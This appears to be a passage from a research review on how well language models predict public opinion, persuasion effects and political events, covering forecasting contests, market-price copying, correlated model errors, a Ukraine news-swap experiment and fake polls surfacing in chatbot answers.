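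Making the simulated people more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of how similar respondents had answered, the individual answers became more accurate, but the error in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine cases. For Claude's predictions of environmental action, it rose from 8 to 44 points. A different prompt, which had the models reason from a person's values to beliefs to behavior, reduced the error in eight of nine cases. A researcher who chose between the two prompts by how well they matched ordinary survey answers would have picked the one that was worse at predicting effects.

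The models responded to what the messages argued, but only in their predictions about beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote a message to reverse its persuasive force, GPT's predicted effects on beliefs fell, as they should have, but its predictions of action showed no such pattern. The models also overstated how closely people's actions match their beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was only 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 among GPT's simulated participants with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. People who write about politics may well assume that others act on their convictions, and a model could have learned that assumption from their writing. The overstatement could also come from a tendency to make each simulated person coherent. Li and Ji did not test what caused it.

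Training a model on past experiments makes its answers more like people's, but it is less clear whether it improves predictions of effects. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, gathered 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. They tuned two small open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. They measured the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real answers under each condition, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect match. Tuning reduced the distance for the model Qwen 2.5 by 26 percent, from 0.205 to 0.151. GPT-4o scored 0.174. Spreading the answers evenly over the scale scored 0.203, so the untuned Qwen did no better than an even spread.

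This measure, though, compares whole sets of answers, not the differences between conditions. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.151 means getting the share of "yes" answers wrong by 15 points, while a typical message might move that share by 3. A model could ignore the message and add only 0.03 to its distance. The same problem affects the study's most impressive figure, a 71 percent improvement on new conditions when the model had trained on other conditions of the same experiments. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models may already predict how a change of condition shifts answers and mainly get the starting point wrong. That may be right, but a model that had only learned how people usually answer the question would also have improved a great deal.

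### Polls on Reddit and Weibo

Mao, Tao and Wang (2026) collected 1,959 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo for *MindVote*, on subjects from video games to immigration, and translated each one to make 3,918. Fifteen models predicted how the votes had split, using notes about the platform and the topic. The models predicted existing opinion rather than a change in it, but the task tests whether they can anticipate how a particular crowd will respond to something new.

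OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 0.892 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Predicting an even split across the options would have scored 0.701, and random variation among voters limited the best achievable score to 0.972. But o3 identified the most popular option only 58 percent of the time. Western models did better on Reddit and Chinese models did better on Weibo. Translating the polls made little difference, which suggests that the advantage came more from knowing the culture than from knowing the language.

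The people who vote in these polls chose to join the platform, visit the page and vote, and nobody weighted their answers to match a population, so they don't represent the general public. Mao and colleagues' notes to the models describe Reddit's users as 46 percent college-educated, 58 percent American and generally interested in technology. Mao and colleagues also dropped polls with 100 votes or fewer and those that a filter rated as toxic, which may have removed some of the angriest disagreements. Reddit users are also among the people whose tastes shaped GPT-3's training text. A model with an elite skew might predict their polls better than a survey of the public, so a high score on MindVote isn't evidence against that skew.

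Three models tuned on traditional survey data did worse on MindVote than the general-purpose versions. Mao and colleagues conclude that training on surveys makes models less able to handle ordinary online discussion. However, the survey-tuned models started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, while the general-purpose versions had been. This could explain some of the difference, especially as the task required step-by-step reasoning and a strict output format.

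The example errors are more relevant to elite skew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overestimated how many Reddit users would consider paid subscriptions to influencers worthwhile. It also overestimated how keen Weibo users were to buy a new phone and how quickly Reddit users would adopt the name "X" for Twitter. In each case, the model's prediction was closer to what companies and the business press were promoting than to what users thought. Mao and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate different types of error, so these three can't establish a pattern, but the rest of the data would be worth checking for one.

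### Do models share experts' mistakes?

People who work in persuasion may not know much about which messages persuade. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) compares the budgets that marketers at a large company gave to more than 1,000 advertisements with how the advertisements performed. Budgets had a correlation of 0.08 with clicks, and the highest correlation with any performance measure was 0.21. Budgets are an imperfect sign of marketers' confidence in an advertisement, since marketers also spend money to reach a particular audience or meet a deadline. There is also some doubt about the comparison because the correlation between budgets and the number of times people saw an advertisement was only 0.04, though a larger budget should buy more views.

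Academic experts did much better in Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* The forecasts of 119 experts correlated at 0.87 with the measured effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89, and GPT-3.5's at 0.07.

GPT-4 and the experts were equally accurate, but they may have made different mistakes. Given those two figures, the correlation between their forecasts could mathematically be anything from 0.55 to almost 1. It would be about 0.77 if their errors were unrelated and near 1 if their errors were nearly identical. Researchers who have both sets of forecasts could calculate it in minutes.

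There is indirect evidence that models and people make at least partly different mistakes. Bickley reports that, in the *Nature* study, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. For example, if a message moves opinion by 4 points, and people predict 7 while a model predicts 2, the average of 4.5 is closer than either prediction. If both had predicted 7, averaging would not have helped. The improvement doesn't rule out a shared bias, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ.

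No study appears to have compared predictions by models, experts and the general public on the same measured effects. Lippert and colleagues tested university students separately from the experts. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4 with pooled human forecasts for the survey experiments and with pooled expert forecasts for the megastudies. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether a model's mistakes resemble those of experts in particular or those of people in general.

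*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) is the closest study to a three-way comparison, and it is evidence against an elite skew. It compares eight models' judgments about contracts with those of lay people and legal professionals. Lay people tend to believe that courts will enforce terms they never truly agreed to and consider unfair, while professionals are more skeptical. All eight models showed the lay pattern, and most were closer overall to lay people than to professionals, even though lawyers presumably write most of the text about contract law. However, the models answered in the role of people described to them, and they gave judgments about the contracts instead of predicting anyone's reaction.

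## Forecasting systems scored on real events

The evidence so far concerns what models believe about the public and how they expect people to react. It doesn't show whether their forecasts of events err toward elite expectations. Public forecasting contests are the obvious place to test that. In these contests, AI systems and skilled people give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, and the organizers score them as the outcomes become known. Using future events rules out most leakage. The best systems now do about as well as the best people, but the organizers mainly measure accuracy, and an accurate forecaster's errors can still lean in one direction.

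### How a forecasting system works

A language model can answer a forecasting question from memory, but a forecasting system adds a *scaffold*, a program that guides the model through research before it gives a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the scaffold built by the company Cassi AI. The scaffold breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent pages and discards the irrelevant or outdated ones. For a question about whether an outsider will become governor, the sub-questions might cover the latest polls, the local economy and how often similar candidates have won. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

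For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7 percent and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but all three forecasts could share the same error, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

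A bot's instructions can matter as much as the research it uses. The forecasting site Metaculus runs its own bots, and for yes-or-no questions it prompts them to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. It also tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is sensible advice for most questions, but it could lower a bot's estimate for an outsider candidate even if the model had learned no bias against outsiders from its training text. It could also raise the estimate for a populist who already holds office.

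*FutureEval*, Metaculus' summary of lessons from its bot contests, reports that winning bots used an average of 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others. Most winners also combined several forecasts, adjusted the result for past over- or underconfidence, and capped extreme probabilities. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

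### Where the best systems stand

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions" generated from published statistics and records, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month or whether the number of riots in the Philippines will rise. The other half are "market questions" taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties. ForecastBench compares the AI systems' forecasts with those of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

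*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reported that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. Cassi's system ranked first, with a p-value of 0.41 for its difference from the superforecasters, which means that chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size between equally accurate forecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The contest therefore found no statistically significant difference between these systems and the superforecasters, but this does not show that they are equally accurate.

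Metaculus compares the two more directly, because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. It pools the forecasts of ten professionals and those of the ten best bots, then scores one team against the other. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*),

where *b* is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability the humans gave to it. A negative score means the humans did better.

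| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the shortfall is about a quarter of 1 percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so the gap is no evidence that the professionals were better forecasters. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

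Some forecasters who doubted the systems have changed their minds. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he concludes that they are now close. He works with Preseen, so he isn't neutral, but the contest results support his conclusion.

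Campaigns and governments often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a party is to win if it nominates a certain candidate. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on them. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since but were still behind superforecasters.

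### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better. They also answered different questions than today's systems do, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that an average of about eight superforecasters answered each question, compared with at least 16 in Good Judgment's own work.

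The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In the meantime, the Metaculus results resolve much of the objection. Metaculus's professionals led by a large margin in the 2025 seasons, but their lead has since nearly disappeared. Good Judgment cited these professionals in July as evidence that people still led by a large margin.

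The objection about market prices is harder to answer. ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets systems see the market price for each market question, recorded ten days before forecasts are due, and some models have simply repeated it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any entry forecast more accurately than the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, since a few of the 527 would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017. The test was slightly harsh on the entries because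 it used the price on the day forecasts were due instead of the older price in the prompt, though a system with web access could often have looked up the newer one.

ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without showing them the market price. On its 100-point index, where always answering 50 percent scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The models got nearly all their accuracy on these questions from the market price, then lost some of that accuracy by changing it.

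Access to market prices makes the scores less informative about the AI systems' own judgment, although it doesn't give them an unfair advantage, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. A close match between a system's forecast and the market price doesn't prove copying, since two accurate forecasts of the same event will be similar anyway. In a test by the *Financial Times*, as summarized by Good Judgment, an AI system matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and in explaining its forecast for one decision, it wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

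A system that copies the market price also copies any error in it. In the 2026 Senate races, for example, prices on the exchange Polymarket gave the Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan lower odds than the superforecasters did, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Copying could also hide a model's own elite skew. Kalshi's traders were unrepresentative, but their bets did not follow the politics of their home areas. If market prices have little lean, a model that repeats them will appear to have little too. Its own lean would return on questions that have no market, such as a town's vote on a new school tax, where a campaign would most need a model.

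### How a lean hides in a good score

A model that matches superforecasters or markets could still share their blind spots. Neither people who forecast world events as a hobby or profession nor Kalshi's traders are a cross-section of the public. Superforecasters' records are some evidence against blind spots, since a forecaster who keeps losing points on the same kind of question is unlikely to become a superforecaster. But that evidence is weak if such questions are rare, and weaker still if the bias lowers scores only slightly.

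The cost of a lean is easy to calculate. If an event has a true probability *p* and a system forecasts *q*, its expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so it remains even for a perfect forecast. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. Suppose an outsider candidate has a 60 percent chance of winning and the system forecasts 55 percent. Its expected score is 0.24 + 0.0025 = 0.2425, compared with 0.24 for a perfect forecast.

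The 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025 was eight times the 0.0025 difference made by that 5-point lean. For this kind of error alone to create a 0.020 gap, a system would have to be off by about 14 points on every question. Small differences are also hard to distinguish from chance. A difference of 0.0025 would need about 1,500 independent questions like this one to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for significance.

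The Metaculus score is no more sensitive. Forecasting 55 percent when the true probability is 60 percent lowers the score by an average of about 0.5 points per question. In the spring contest, the 95 percent confidence interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so a 5-percentage-point lean on every question could have gone undetected.

A real elite skew would be even harder to detect because it would affect only some of the questions. In a sample of 1,502 Polymarket questions discussed below, 64 were about politics. If a system were off by 10 points on all of those and perfect on the rest, its average score would rise by 0.01 × 64 / 1,502, or about 0.0004. A skew would also be hard to detect on many of ForecastBench's market questions. Dominus found that half of them had prices within 5 points of 0 or 100 percent, where the outcome was already close to settled.

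A 5-point error is harmless in most single forecasts, but it matters more to someone who makes many similar decisions. If twenty ballot measures each have a 60 percent chance of passing, a donor should expect 12 to pass, while a system that leans 5 points against them would predict 11. With a 15-point lean it would predict 9, and the donor might give up on measures that are more likely than not to pass.

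### Results on political questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) scores political questions separately, which is more informative than an overall average. It gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions, without access to search or market prices. The table shows Brier scores for the questions that resolved after June 2025. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216 on the full set.

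| Model | All questions | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.165 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.205 |

Five of the six models did slightly better on politics than overall, so politics does not seem to be a special weakness. But the political questions may have been easier, and there were at most 64 of them per model. Scores on the 34 geopolitical questions ranged from 0.102 for Opus 4.1 to 0.229 for its successor, Opus 4.6. Such a large gap between related models suggests that scores from so few questions are not very reliable. Some questions resolved before the newer Claude models' training data ended, so leakage may have improved those models' scores. All six models are well behind the systems that now match superforecasters.

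These scores do not show the direction of the errors. No forecasting contest appears to have published signed errors on political questions, either overall or for populist or outsider candidates. ForecastBench reports scores by question source, and Metaculus's spring analysis reports them by question format. ForecastBench also publishes its forecasts, so researchers could label the political questions and calculate the signed errors.

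The closest published result concerns a different bias, a tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes." In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. On average, Claude Sonnet overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14.

A bias toward "yes" can look like a political bias. Suppose a model adds 10 percentage points to the probability of every "yes," and an outsider has a 30 percent chance of beating an establishment candidate. If the question is whether the outsider will win, the model gives 40 percent and seems to favor outsiders. If the question is whether the establishment candidate will win, it gives 80 percent, which leaves the outsider 20 percent, and it seems to underrate outsiders. Forecasting contest questions may well name the surprising outcome more often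 than the expected one, so counting overestimates and underestimates without accounting for wording could hide an elite bias or make one appear where none exists.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Many forecasting systems average the answers of several models. If all the major models learned the same conventional wisdom from similar text, neither averaging them nor switching between them would remove it.

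Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the signed errors of his three models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that he cites as typical for human forecasters. He concludes that the models act like a single oracle with some noise. That probably overstates their similarity, because each error is a forecast minus an outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If every event in a set has a 60 percent chance, and two models forecast 60 percent with independent mistakes of about 5 points, their errors will be around −40 points when an event happens and +60 when it doesn't. The correlation between their errors will be about 0.99.

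Some of the overlap is probably real. On the questions least likely to have leaked, the three models had Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.25, while the Metaculus community scored 0.10, so much of the models' error was avoidable. Li and colleagues also found that models' squared errors correlated more strongly on questions that resolved after June 2025 (0.62) than on those that resolved before 2025 (0.42). However, squared errors have the same problem with shared outcomes.

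Outside forecasting, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a measure that avoids part of this problem. It counts how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models from the same developer. If forecasting works the same way, better models will have fewer blind spots, but the remaining ones will be more widely shared.

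Models still differ enough for combining them to be useful. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used ForecastBench data on 70 AI forecasters, divided into 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, a weighted combination of two weaker models did at least as well as the group's best single model. But in the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots did worse against the professionals than a team of the ten best, scoring −12.08 rather than −0.26. Verasight found that adding Claude to GPT barely improved its simulated surveys, which suggests that models may be more alike in how they simulate public opinion than in how they forecast events.

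Peng and colleagues also cite research showing that more accurate models produce forecasts closer to those of human crowds. This could be because both are getting closer to the truth, or because models are learning the crowd's habits, including its bad ones. To tell which, researchers would have to look at cases where the crowd was wrong.

In an early study, Spiro compared the average signed errors of models and people in five subject areas, including technology, economics and geopolitics. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87 on 199 questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and −0.28 on 60 later questions. Spiro concludes that models inherited human biases from their training data. The timing at least makes it unlikely that people had copied the models, since few forecasters had access to one before ChatGPT.

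The evidence for inheritance is thin. A correlation across five subjects can be high by chance (p = 0.053). The models and the people were also scored on the same outcomes, so if technology arrived more slowly than anyone could reasonably have expected, both would have overestimated it without either learning from the other. The people were Metaculus users, who are unusually skilled forecasters, and Spiro had no forecasts from ordinary people for comparison. ForecastBench has collected forecasts from superforecasters and from members of the public, though Bastani and colleagues describe even the second group as educated. A better test of where the models' errors come from would be to check which group's errors they resemble more.

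## Experiments that change what the model reads

Comparing a model's errors with people's can suggest where its blind spots come from, but it can't separate what the model learned in training from what it read just before answering. A forecasting system that searches the web draws on both. To separate the two, researchers keep the model fixed, change the text in its prompt and compare the forecasts. If everything else is the same, any systematic difference comes from the text.

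### Forecasts of the war in Ukraine

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They took 111 questions about Ukraine from Polymarket, covering January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 were about territory, such as whether Russia would capture a certain city by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy. At about eight dates per question, each model predicted what the market price would be at seven later times, from six hours to a week ahead. This produced about 93,000 predictions under five conditions:

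| Condition | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Market data | A description of the market and its current price |
| Chart | Market data and a chart of past prices |
| News | Market data and English-language news |
| Full English context | Market data, chart, news, a map of the front and comments by Polymarket traders |
| Ukrainian sources added | The full English context plus Ukrainian casualty reports, defense news and posts from 16 Telegram channels |

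The next table shows the average signed error, in percentage points, of the one-week forecasts about territory. A positive number means the model forecast a higher price for Russian capture than the later market price.

| Model | Market data | Full English context | Ukrainian sources added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
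| Average | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

Khandoga and colleagues attribute the 2.0-point lean without news to training, but falling prices could also explain it. Only 3 of the 65 territorial questions resolved "yes", so most prices must have fallen toward zero at some point. A forecaster who just repeated the current price would then have been too high on average, even with no view about the war. The lean was also close to zero for one-day forecasts and grew with the time horizon, as it would if falling prices caused it. Khandoga and colleagues did compare the models with a forecast of no change in price, but they used the comparison to judge the models' accuracy, not the direction of their errors.

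The extra 1.4 points are better evidence of bias from the text, because falling prices affect both conditions equally and cancel out in the subtraction. The increase was statistically significant for Pro and GPT-5-mini but not for Flash (p = 0.066). Flash and Pro share training data, yet the English context shifted Pro's forecasts nearly five times as much as Flash's. Khandoga and colleagues suspect that Pro's deeper reasoning amplified what it read, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

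Calling the cause "English news" is imprecise, because the full context also included the chart, the map and the traders' comments. With market data alone, Pro's average error was 3.5 percent larger than that of the no-change forecast. It was 5.9 percent larger with news added and 15.5 percent larger with the full context, so most of the increase in Pro's error came after the news was added. For the other two models, news alone accounted for more than half of the increase.

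### The model that knew the outcomes

When the English context shifted a forecast toward Russian capture, the shift was wrong 64 to 72 percent of the time. The text may have been misleading, or the models may have known too little to interpret it. To test this, Khandoga and colleagues added a control, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose training data included the period when the questions resolved. With market data alone, its forecasts leaned only 0.35 points toward capture, and its average error was 10.4 percent smaller than the no-change forecast's. But when the English context shifted its forecasts toward capture, the shift was wrong 72 percent of the time, about as often as for Flash and GPT-5-mini. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that misleading text is the main cause.

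The error rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The test compared it with 50 percent, as if prices were equally likely to rise or fall. If prices fell in 70 percent of the periods, a model that raised its forecasts at random would be wrong 70 percent of the time. The error rate should instead be compared with the share of periods in which prices fell. Reading the English context also reduced the control's overall accuracy only slightly, from a 10.4 percent advantage over the no-change forecast to 9.4 percent.

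The results on diplomatic questions are more persuasive. The same kind of English context did not make forecasts about negotiations and sanctions less accurate, and it made Flash's slightly more accurate, so adding context does not reduce accuracy in general. Khandoga and colleagues also reworded the territorial questions to ask whether Russia would *fail* to capture a place. They report that the wording did not explain the pattern, so a simple preference for answering "yes" is an unlikely cause.

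### What the Ukrainian sources changed

Ukrainian sources reduced the lean of all three models, but only by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The forecasts were also more accurate on average than with the English context alone, though the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.10 to 0.37). All three models were still less accurate than when they had read no news. On diplomatic questions, the Ukrainian military sources made Flash and Pro about 6 percent less accurate.

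The models read the Ukrainian material on top of the English material, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have forecast from Ukrainian sources alone. It also can't show that the Ukrainian sources had better information, because all 16 Telegram channels took the Ukrainian side. A source that always played down Russian advances would reduce the models' lean toward forecasting Russian capture even if its information was no better.

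Polymarket overestimated the chance of Russian captures by 3.5 percentage points compared with what happened. Khandoga and colleagues describe the models' 3.4-point lean as nearly matching the market's, but they measured the models' lean against the market price and the market's against the outcomes. If the market's error was similar in the weeks they scored, the models were closer to 7 points too high. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few captures. One more "yes" among the 65 questions would have raised the share of captures by 1.5 points.

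The lean also accounts for only 2 to 9 percent of the models' average squared error. For a lean of 3.4 points, that implies typical errors of 11 to 24 points.

Results from one war may not apply to others. Russia was attacking during this period but usually failed to take the named places by the deadline, so models that read text focused on its attacks made forecasts that were too high. During a rapid advance, the same style of reporting might have led to accurate forecasts, or even forecasts that were too low.

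### Is an English-language slant an elite blind spot?

The experiment compares countries and languages, not elites and the public. American outlets supplied 63 percent of the English articles. Many of the English articles came from news agencies and mainstream outlets, but the most common sources also included the *Daily Mail* and the conservative forum Free Republic. The Ukrainian channels belonged to brigade commanders, journalists and military analysts, who are at least as elite as the people they supplemented. Whether a city falls also doesn't depend on public opinion.

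One question was whether President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before June. The three models that didn't know the outcome put the probability at 91 to 95 percent, reasoning that a pope's funeral requires formal dress. They missed that Zelenskyy had stopped wearing suits when Russia invaded in 2022, as a political statement. Khandoga and colleagues write that any Ukrainian would have predicted differently. They didn't ask any Ukrainians, but if they are right, this is an outsider's blind spot that even a Ukrainian with no education or influence would not share.

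Their analysis of expert sources bears more directly on elite blind spots. The models cited the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, in 51.5 percent of their forecasts about the week ahead. The forecasts that cited it got the direction of the price right 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.8 percent for the rest. The models may have relied on the institute too much, or its reports may come up most in hard cases. Khandoga and colleagues caution that the pattern is only a correlation.

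A model's citations also don't reliably show what influenced its forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed articles from the prompts of a small forecasting model and checked whether its written reasoning changed along with its forecast. In 23 percent of the cases where an article had a large influence, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. To find out whether the think tank's reports made the models' forecasts less accurate, researchers would have to delete the reports and run the forecasts again.

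There is some evidence that models favor institutional sources over ordinary people. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and attributed each version to an invented source. Eleven of the models favored the version from a government or newspaper over the version from a named individual or social media user. If this carries over to forecasting, a system could retrieve a balanced mix of sources and still give more weight to the elite ones.

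That condition is far from certain, since trusting a civil registry about a date of birth is sensible, and the experiment involved no opinions or forecasts. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse the preference. The amount of text on each side may therefore matter as much as who wrote it, which would favor whoever publishes most.

### Swapping sources on other subjects

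Territorial disputes offer a similar test, because each country's sources give a different account. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked models in the claimants' languages who owns 251 disputed territories. They supplied Wikipedia passages either in the language of the question or in several languages. Their measure of geopolitical bias compares answers in the language of the country in control with answers in the other claimants' languages. For the model Command-R, this measure fell from 28.7 without passages to 12.2 with passages in the question's language and 5.9 with passages in several languages.

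*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) repeats the test with articles from state media. Pooling articles from all the claimants, rather than using one country's media, made answers more consistent across languages but not more factual. State media reduced factual accuracy in 8 of 16 comparisons and improved it in 2, while Wikipedia improved it in 7 of 8. The test counted answers as factual if they agreed with Wikipedia, which gave Wikipedia passages a built-in advantage. It used models from 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

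A user can unintentionally change a model's sources by asking in another language. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), which covers seven AI systems, reports that questions in Russian led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English. Training can also make answers differ by language. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English, and they link this to state media in the training data. A test that changes only the language of the question can therefore mix bias from retrieved sources with bias from training, so researchers also have to control the retrieved text.

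Other experiments add or remove news without changing its slant. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models forecast 100 events after seeing news, market prices, both or neither. News improved the average Brier score and seemed to help more in politics than in sports or entertainment. But models that saw only market prices did nearly as well as those that saw both. This may explain why news looks less useful in the Ukraine experiment, where every condition included the current price. A good price already reflects much of the news, so the articles had little to add and could still mislead the models.

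News also makes some forecasts worse, which averages hide. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a model that changed a correct forecast about tariffs to a wrong one after reading headlines that called an increase to 150 percent likely. Conventional wisdom could enter forecasts this way, because the model treated commentators' expectations as evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports that giving small models the full sequence of news updates brought no consistent improvement over giving them only the latest one.

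A bias from training can also persist after a model reads new evidence. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 whether conflict deaths in each of 22 countries would rise at least 30 percent above their recent level during a given month. English-language coverage of these countries ranged from 0.29 articles per violent event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Given only the country and the dates, Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, though only 53 occurred. GPT-4o predicted no escalations in the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries and missed the five that occurred.

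Nemkova then also gave the models the number of violent events in each of the previous three months. GPT-4o's overall F1 score, which rewards catching real escalations and avoiding false alarms, fell from 0.333 to 0.168, and Llama's fell from 0.374 to 0.252. A simple regression with no information identifying the country scored 0.402. Nemkova concludes that the models' fixed assumptions about countries interfered with their use of the evidence.

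The comparison was somewhat unfair to the language models because the regression had data on recent deaths, while they had only counts of events. Giving the same answer for a country every month is also not very surprising when a model has no recent data. The drop after adding evidence is harder to attribute to missing data, and it suggests that better sources won't always correct what a model learned in training.

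### Polls withheld and polls invented

Wheeler's midterm test is a small, informal version of these experiments. In the first round, two weeks before the election, the ten chatbots consulted polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own election model, and all of them called the Senate correctly. Without the polls, six changed their answer and got it wrong. They may have relied on what they had learned in training, when Republicans held the chamber. Their error favored Republicans, even though audits find left-leaning opinions in models. They did not make this error when they had current information.

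Access to information doesn't always help. Parikh and colleagues found that web search did not reliably fix models' estimates of candidates' popularity. Wheeler's test also covers only one election, with one answer per chatbot in each round. He points out that the chatbots were all reading the same few websites, so their unanimous answers count for little more than a single opinion. Asking who will win doesn't reveal a lean in the expected margin, such as one copied from the 2026 polls.

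Shared sources become a bigger problem when one of them is false. On October 20, 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. Greene (2026) reports in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* that the firm called the fabrication an "experimental project" meant to expose weaknesses in the polling industry. Before the admission, several major aggregators, including *The New York Times*, had included the firm's numbers in their polling averages.

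For *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, Innovating for the Public Good (2026) searched for the fake polls in 151,872 answers collected from seven platforms since July. It found them in 869 answers, or about 0.6 percent, covering 15 of 63 races. Microsoft's Copilot gave 298 of these, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147 and Gemini 13. Another 41 came from ordinary Google results. None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website. Nearly all cited aggregators, whose tables listed the fake polls beside real ones. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none that the organization reviewed questioned the pollster.

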